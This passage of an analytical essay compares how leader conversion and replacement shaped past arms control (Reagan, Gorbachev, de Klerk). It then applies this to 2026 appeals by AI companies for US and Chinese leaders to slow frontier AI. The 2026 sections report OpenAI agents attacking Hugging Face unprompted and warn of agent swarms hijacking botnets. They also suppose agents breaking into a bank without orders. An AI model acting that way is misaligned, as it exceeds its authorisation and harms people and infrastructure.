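Gorbachev also relied on replacing officials to carry out his new policies. Within four months of taking office, he had moved the long-serving foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to a ceremonial post and appointed Eduard Shevardnadze, who had almost no experience of diplomacy. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss the defence minister and other senior officers.

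### Reagan

Ronald Reagan is the main example of a leader who changed course while in office. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In January 1984 he gave a speech calling for dialogue, and by 1988 he strongly supported arms control. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer argued that the change began with the 1984 speech, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power, so Gorbachev could not have caused it.

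Several events in late 1983 may have influenced Reagan. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In November NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Reagan later learned that some Soviet officials had feared a real attack. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised by how many Soviet leaders were afraid of the United States.

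If this account is right, Reagan changed his mind more about the Soviet Union than about nuclear weapons, which he had hated for years. In terms of the payoff model, he already rated the danger as high, but his estimate of the chance that Moscow would hold back rose.

Reagan's turn toward negotiation also has less flattering explanations. He faced an election in 1984, and many voters worried about war. He had also spent three years building up American forces and believed he could now negotiate from strength. His advisers changed too, so even the best example of conversion includes some replacement. George Shultz, who favoured talks, became secretary of state in 1982, and Caspar Weinberger, who distrusted them, left the Pentagon shortly before the INF Treaty was signed.

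### De Klerk

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered the programme to end. South Africa had dismantled the bombs by the time it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk announced in 1993 that they had existed.

The threat to South Africa had receded before F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle its nuclear weapons. In December 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in southern Africa. De Klerk also planned to end apartheid and wanted other countries to accept South Africa again, which the weapons made harder. Some critics suspect he did not want to leave them to a government led by Nelson Mandela's party.

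De Klerk later said he had never seen a use for such a weapon in what was a bush war. He had known about the programme as a minister in the early 1980s but lacked the power to stop it. South Africa is therefore mostly a case of replacement, in which a sceptic gained that power. *Denuclearization*, a student paper that compares South Africa with Argentina and Brazil, finds that all three were reasonably secure when they gave up their programmes, but judges that new leaders were critical in each. Because each country had both a new leader and better security, the three cases cannot show whether a new leader would have been enough alone.

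### Why voters believe a hawk

Hawks prefer confrontation with rivals, and doves prefer compromise. Voters know less than their leaders about a foreign threat, so they have to judge a peace proposal partly by who makes it. The table uses invented figures for voters who initially think an AI agreement with China has a 0.3 chance of being wise.

| Who proposes the agreement | Chance of proposing it if wise | Chance of proposing it if unwise | Voters' belief after the proposal |
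|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 95% | 70% | 0.37 |
| Hawk | 40% | 5% | 0.77 |

The dove's proposal hardly changes voters' views, because she would probably have made it anyway. The hawk's proposal is much better evidence that an agreement is wise, since she would almost never make it without a good reason. But when an agreement would be wise, the hawk proposes one only 40 per cent of the time.

Hawks may gain votes by compromising, too. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that learn over time whether they can cooperate with an adversary they distrust. Schultz notes that diplomacy moves a hawkish party towards the political centre, where it may find more voters. In American survey experiments, voters were more confident in a hawk's peace initiative and more inclined to see the hawk as a moderate. The INF Treaty illustrates the advantage. The Senate approved it by 93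 votes to 5, whereas Jimmy Carter's last arms treaty never came to a vote, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason for that.

This advantage depends on elections. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) argues that hawks are better placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies. An autocrat does not need to convince voters, so a dove can act on her preferences, and foreign governments like dealing with someone who wants an agreement. Goldfien's two cases fit this pattern. Reagan and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin were hawks who could win support at home, while Gorbachev and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat were doves with few voters to worry about. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, particularly as Goldfien chose well-known successes.

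Foreign audiences may well trust a dove more than a hawk. In two survey experiments in 2021, about 4,600 Americans read that a fictional Russian leader was closing military bases in the Arctic. When the United States was stronger there, they were more willing to close American bases in return if the Russian leader had a reputation for diplomacy. When Russia was stronger, that reputation helped only if he closed enough bases to make the United States stronger. An American hawk who came to favor restraint in AI might therefore convince American voters but still face suspicion in Beijing.

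Goldfien's reasoning suggests that the most promising pair for an AI agreement would be an American hawk and a Chinese dove. Trump has some of Reagan's advantage because he campaigned on being tough with China. Xi Jinping is not known as a dove, and because he controls the party, nobody can easily push him into acting like one.

### How a new leader can make a rival nervous

In a 2007 paper, *The Turnover Trap*, the political scientist Scott Wolford argued that rivals do not know how determined a new leader is. A new leader therefore has a reason to act tough early on, to deter rivals from taking advantage later. Even a leader who privately favoured restraint in AI might begin by announcing a larger AI programme.

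This problem is worse after some changes of leader than others. Inkstick's *The Leftovers Part I* explains that foreign governments can assume policies will stay much the same when a party wins re-election under a new leader. They have more to fear when an opposition party takes over, or when a new autocrat inherits great personal power over foreign policy.

The prospect of a new leader can also calm a rivalry. PRI's *Leftovers* (2021) describes the political scientist Robert Schub's argument about a government that is considering war because an arms race is so expensive. If the rival's leader may soon fall, the government has a reason to wait, because the successor might be easier to live with. If the successor is worse, the government can still go to war. In AI, however, waiting is safe only if the rival cannot gain a decisive lead in the meantime.

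A rival may also try to influence who stays in office. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that an adversary should concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, since a dove who wins no concessions may lose office to someone less willing to compromise. If a future American president wanted an AI agreement and her opponent promised to withdraw from it, Beijing would have a reason to offer her better terms before the election.

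*The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, published in the Journal of Politics, reports that when an international crisis is likely, changes of leadership tend to bring in more hawkish leaders. A worsening AI race could therefore make a change of leadership less likely to bring in a more cooperative leader when restraint is most urgent.

### From Biden to Trump

Replacing Joe Biden with Donald Trump in January 2025 was about as large a change of leadership as American politics allows. Trump came from the other party, had different supporters and brought in different advisers. The table compares Biden's AI policies with those from Trump's first year back in office.

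| Subject | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | American leadership in safe AI | American dominance in AI |
| Large training runs | Developers had to report them and share safety test results | Revoked the order on his first day |
| Advanced chips for China | Tightened controls three times | Kept most controls but allowed sales of some better chips |
| Data centres | Offered federal land for them | Offered federal land and faster permits |
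| Government testing of models | Set up an AI Safety Institute | Renamed it and focused it more on national security |

Replacing the president changed a good deal within a few months. Trump abolished the reporting requirement without Congress, because Biden had created it by executive order. A law would have been harder to remove. This fits Leeds and Mattes's argument that democracies are consistent because their rules slow down new leaders, since those rules apply much less to decisions a president can make alone.

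Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and neither limited how capable an AI system American companies could build. Biden's order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs but did not prohibit any. Advocates who tried to influence the 2024 election might have saved the reporting rule, but they would not have obtained a halt to AI development, whoever won.

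The comparison covers only one change of president, and neither candidate had campaigned for a halt. It shows that replacing a leader achieves little when all the likely winners share the main goal. Voters could get a different result only if someone with a different goal could realistically win, so the advocate would first have to persuade a candidate or a party.

### Two political calendars and a faster technology

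The United States will next change presidents in January 2029, unless Trump leaves early. Elections for the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate come every two years, and the next are in November 2028. A president can replace advisers at any time, and many do. Reagan had six national security advisers in eight years.

China has no comparable date for a change of leader. Xi has led the Communist Party since November 2012, and in 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency. The party could give him a fourth term as its leader at its next congress, in the autumn of 2027. He was born in 1953 and has not named a successor. Waiting for a new leader would mean relying on his illness or death, or on a revolt within the party.

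Turnover is higher below Xi. At the 2022 congress, 13 of the 24 members of the Politburo, the group of senior officials who run the party, were new. This turnover may not produce new policies, because most of the places went to Xi's allies, who owed their promotion to him. In the earlier example, the newcomers to the legislature scored 0.4 higher than the people they replaced. If a leader chooses newcomers because they agree with him, that difference could be close to zero, and even high turnover would change little.

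AI is advancing quickly compared with how often the United States and China change leaders. In 2025 the research organization METR found that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster than that more recently. If it kept doubling every seven months from December 2026, AI systems could handle tasks nearly three times as long by China's 2027 party congress, about twelve times as long when the next American president takes office, and about a thousand times as long by the 2032 congress. The trend may not last, and the ability to complete longer tasks is not the same as superintelligence. But a plan that needed new leaders in both countries could easily take longer than the pace of AI development allows.

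Converting a leader can be much quicker than waiting for a new one. Reagan's tone changed within a year. But the experiments on mayors and councillors suggest that people usually change their minds only slightly, especially when they have already taken a public position. An advocate with little time may still have to try to convert a leader, most obviously in China, where the present leader could remain in power throughout the period that matters.

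### Persuading people before they take office

Besides trying to convert today's leaders or waiting for new ones, advocates can try to persuade people who may soon hold office. These people have usually made fewer public commitments on AI than current leaders, and they may have more time to listen.

Whether an advocate does better to focus on the sitting president or on possible successors depends partly on how long she can wait. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she has a 2 per cent chance of convincing the president and a 10 per cent chance of convincing any one possible successor. She can reach six candidates, who together have a 75 per cent chance of supplying the next president. The chance that the next president will be someone she has convinced is then 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5 per cent. Trying to convince the candidates is the better choice only if there is more than about a 27 per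 cent chance (2 ÷ 7.5) that January 2029 will be soon enough.

Candidates can also become less open to persuasion as an election approaches. A senator who agreed in private that superintelligence was dangerous might still promise to beat China once she was running for president, and would then have a position to defend.

Advisers are often easier to reach than leaders, and they can outlast the politician who first appoints them. In May 1983 Gorbachev, then the party official in charge of agriculture, visited Canada and had a long, frank talk with the Soviet ambassador, Alexander Yakovlev, while they waited for their host at an Ontario farm. They agreed about much of what was wrong with their country, almost two years before either could act on it. Yakovlev returned to Moscow soon after the talk and became one of Gorbachev's closest advisers on reform.

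Opponents of restraint can prepare advisers in the same way. The Committee on the Present Danger, an American group founded in 1976, argued that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union and campaigned against Carter's arms treaty. Reagan was a member, and he later gave more than thirty other members posts in his administration. People who want to race in AI have more money than those who want to stop, and they can offer future officials jobs between periods in government.

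Reaching China's future advisers is harder for a foreigner. Evangelista noted that the centralized Soviet system kept most outside ideas away from the leadership, but that an idea could become policy quickly once the leader accepted it. Something similar may be true in Beijing. The scientists who advise Chinese officials on AI already meet foreign colleagues at conferences, as Velikhov did in the 1980s. But an official who seemed to have taken his views from Americans could damage his career, so Chinese scientists would have to make the argument themselves, using evidence they had checked in their own laboratories.

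## The 2026 appeals to Washington and Beijing to slow AI

In the second half of 2026, people who build frontier AI asked sitting leaders in the American government, and through them the Chinese government, to slow development. These appeals have come closest so far to a real test of whether argument can overcome a state's interest in racing, although the most prominent advocates asked for much less than a halt.

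### From a petition to a speed limit

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They added that every company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such work.

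*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists senior signatories, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. It asked only that slowing down be made possible later, so a government could have agreed without giving up anything that year. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped it would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Abraham and colleagues think rival states need common knowledge of the danger too, but a statement by American employees could not create that knowledge in Beijing.

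Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

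He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
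2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting, and promised that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This was a sensible promise to make to Washington, but Beijing could also read that the plan would preserve the American lead.

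*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction. Altman also tried flattery, saying that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. This is closer to offering a reward than to persuasion.

### Two refusals on one day

Both governments answered on 14 September. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance of AI. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports both replies. Trump later told an audience by telephone that Amodei's essay "won't stop our progress"; they had come to hear Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia.

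Forlini writes that in China the appeals came across as an attempt to keep the American lead, much like the limits on chip exports. A professor at the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" and noted that it appeared just as the gap between American and Chinese models was shrinking. Amodei had encouraged this reading by repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. But the people quoted were outside observers, and the foreign ministry did not give this reason in its reply.

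The suspicion is reasonable whatever Amodei intended. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and gains one month every quarter. Without a limit, it would catch up in eighteen months. A limit that held both countries to the same pace would keep China six months behind for as long as it lasted. A limit that applied only to the most advanced systems would let China catch up, which American officials would object to. Any agreement on pace therefore also settles who stays ahead, even if both sides care only about safety.

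Neither reply ruled out talks. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. Triolo thought an agreement was still a long way off because the two governments did not yet agree on which models to test, how to test them, or what part governments should play.

### What the governments agreed to

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The words "next round" suggest that officials had met before. If so, the appeals of the previous fortnight may not deserve much credit for the dialogue.

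The White House gave a similar account but added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that the American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is less ambitious than it sounds, because on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The term therefore now covers customer-service chatbots as well as systems that could outthink humanity.

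Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs". It reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone and said the technology must develop under human control.

The channel could still be useful if, for example, AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank without orders. American officials could quickly tell Beijing that the break-in was an accident and not an attack, provided they were willing to admit it and Beijing believed them. The channel is also one of the early steps that MIRI imagines, but it does not limit AI development.

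Four days after Xi left, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord is legally voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

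The accord adopted something close to Amodei's first step, and he signed it, but he told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord's vague mention of future "laws or regulations" was compatible with both views. It sets no shared limit on the pace of AI development, and a company that broke its promise would face only embarrassment.

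The summit softened Trump's position on China only briefly. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected calls for cooperation despite the progress with Xi.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

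Two months earlier, Trump had said that a clever president was the only guardrail America needed, so "joint guardrails" was a real change in language. The cause is unclear, but the appeals, the Hugging Face attack and the wish to announce something at a summit could all have contributed.

The military understanding, if both sides regard it as one, goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But asking that humans be "involved" in decisions sets a weak standard. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice meets it, and neither government can check even that much. The understanding also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the development of a more capable system.

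Restrictions on chips tightened around the time of the meeting. Amodei proposes that Washington seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he sees no contradiction between the two. A Chinese official could easily disagree, because export controls slow China down whether or not the United States restrains itself, and so give Beijing no evidence that Washington would show restraint.

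### The appeals of 30 November

The companies made another, more detailed appeal on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly they could use AI to improve AI. VandeHei and Allen describe a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and a government power to block training or release.

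Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The difference shows a stag hunt within a single industry, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

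Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He praised the White House for the incident channel, but most of his new proposals concerned American companies.

Some people who share his worries thought this was a mistake. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would use it up before the work was done. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would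 resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Such a pause would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes, with the same risk to the state that sends it. Lifland's plan to end the pause if China keeps racing limits that risk, but only if American intelligence agencies notice the racing in time.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A president who believed this reassurance would have less reason to accept the sacrifices described in the rest of Amodei's essay.

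Sacks replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were trying to shape rules in their own favour. He wrote that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of audits, but the many businesses that make small custom models could not. Supporters of regulation answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Even if Sacks were right about who would gain from the rules, the danger could still be real, and a law could exempt models below a certain size.

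### Bills before Congress

In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Members of Congress have since produced serious proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones.

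The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what the companies asked for. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

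The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will then control both houses, so sponsors could reintroduce their bills to a more receptive Congress. Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

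### Cheap measures and expensive ones

The table sorts the measures by what they would cost each state in its rivalry with the other.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Cost to the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed | Almost none |
| AI dialogue | Both governments agreed | Almost none |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent reported an agreement, but not in writing | Small while nobody can check |
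| Voluntary audits of American companies | Six companies signed | Small for the United States, none for China |
| Legal wait before AI improves AI | Amodei proposed it to Congress | Some delay for the United States, none for China |
| Shared speed limit | Both governments dismissed the calls | Large for both, and China might stay behind |
| Halt to frontier development | Neither government proposed it | Largest for both |

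The governments accepted measures near the top of the table and none near the bottom. The first measure they did not adopt, the legal wait, would still be a fairly small burden. A company could keep working with its older models while it waited, so it would lose less than the full 60 to 90 days.

### Why the appeals did not produce a limit

Four explanations seem plausible: the states' strategic interests, distrust of the people making the appeals, domestic politics, and too little time. The overall result, talks without limits, hardly distinguishes between them, and the details are more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks each explanation is equally likely to be the main cause. She puts the chance of talks without limits at 90 per cent if the main cause is strategic interests, 80 per cent if it is distrust, 85 per cent if it is domestic politics, and 90 per cent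 if it is too little time. After seeing that result, she should give each explanation a probability between 23 and 26 per cent. This is also a single case, in which all four causes were present at once.

**Strategic interest** predicts the pattern in the table. It explains China's refusal well, because a limit that preserved the American lead would be a bad deal for Beijing even if Chinese leaders fully accepted the danger. It explains Washington's refusal to make audits compulsory less well, because evaluators inside American laboratories would give China very little advantage, and the administration accepted them as long as they were voluntary.

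The case is also an incomplete test of whether strategic interest defeats argument. Trump's public statements suggest that he never believed AI threatened humanity. If so, the argument failed at the first of the five steps, and it is impossible to tell from the record what he would have done had he believed it. The executives did not argue for a halt, so the case does not test that argument either.

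The appeals were open to distrust because the people making them had a great deal at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit might protect its lead, and new rules might burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies put warnings in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

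They also stood to lose something. Whoever has the best model loses the most by waiting before using each new model to help build the next. The delay to Anthropic's next model was a small but real sacrifice, though investors did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent on the day of the second essay, but one day's trading can have many causes.

Distrust clearly affected how people in China read the proposal, as it did when Americans judged an arms plan they thought came from Gorbachev. It explains less of the response in Washington, where Trump mocked Amodei in mid-September but signed an accord with him two weeks later. The appeal also did not depend entirely on Amodei's word, because rival companies supported it and METR had independently investigated the Hugging Face attack. His forecast of what a stronger swarm could do in 6 to 12 months was harder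 for outsiders to check.

Basu writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that Amodei is a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters. Accepting a limit from Amodei would have looked like a defeat. In September The Star carried a report that Trump blamed China for public anger at American data centres, which gave him a way to explain away opposition at home. Domestic politics fits the choice of a voluntary accord over compulsory audits better than strategic interest does. But it cannot explain why China, which has no comparable elections and no quarrel with Amodei's politics, gave much the same answer on the same day.

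Washington and Beijing had little time to agree on a limit, but in September both rejected the idea itself, and neither asked for more time. Trump seems to have rejected it again after the summit. Xi had arrived in Washington eleven days after Amodei's first essay, and officials usually settle most of a summit's business well before it begins. Amodei's second essay came eleven weeks after his first. The superpowers took years to reach the ABM Treaty, so an agreement by December would have been surprising.

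The four explanations differ more in what they predict for 2027.

| Main obstacle | What to expect in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Strategic interest | More talks, and perhaps joint rules against criminals or terrorists using AI. Chip restrictions continue, and both states refuse a shared limit whoever proposes it. |
| Distrust of the messengers | Company chiefs keep failing, but a similar plan does better when it comes from Chinese and American scientists together, or from a third country. |
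| Domestic politics | The new Congress passes binding rules, or comes close, and the outcome depends on Trump. American policy changes before China's does. |
| Too little time | The dialogue moves on from exchanging views to shared tests of models, and then to advance notice of large training runs. |

Burnham's pact could help test the second explanation because Britain is not competing for the lead, but the test would be imperfect, since Britain is an American ally and Hassabis, who endorsed the pact, works for an American company. The strongest evidence against strategic interest as the explanation would be a binding American limit on the pace of development, adopted without a Chinese promise in return. A law requiring only audits would be much weaker evidence, because audits barely affect the race.

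Progress in the dialogue would be harder to interpret, because governments would begin with shared tests whether they needed more time or meant to keep talking without ever accepting a limit. These motives would become easier to tell apart when officials had to agree on a number, such as the largest training run allowed in either country. If Amodei's forecast is right, the more dangerous swarms could arrive between March and September 2027, possibly before the talks get that far.
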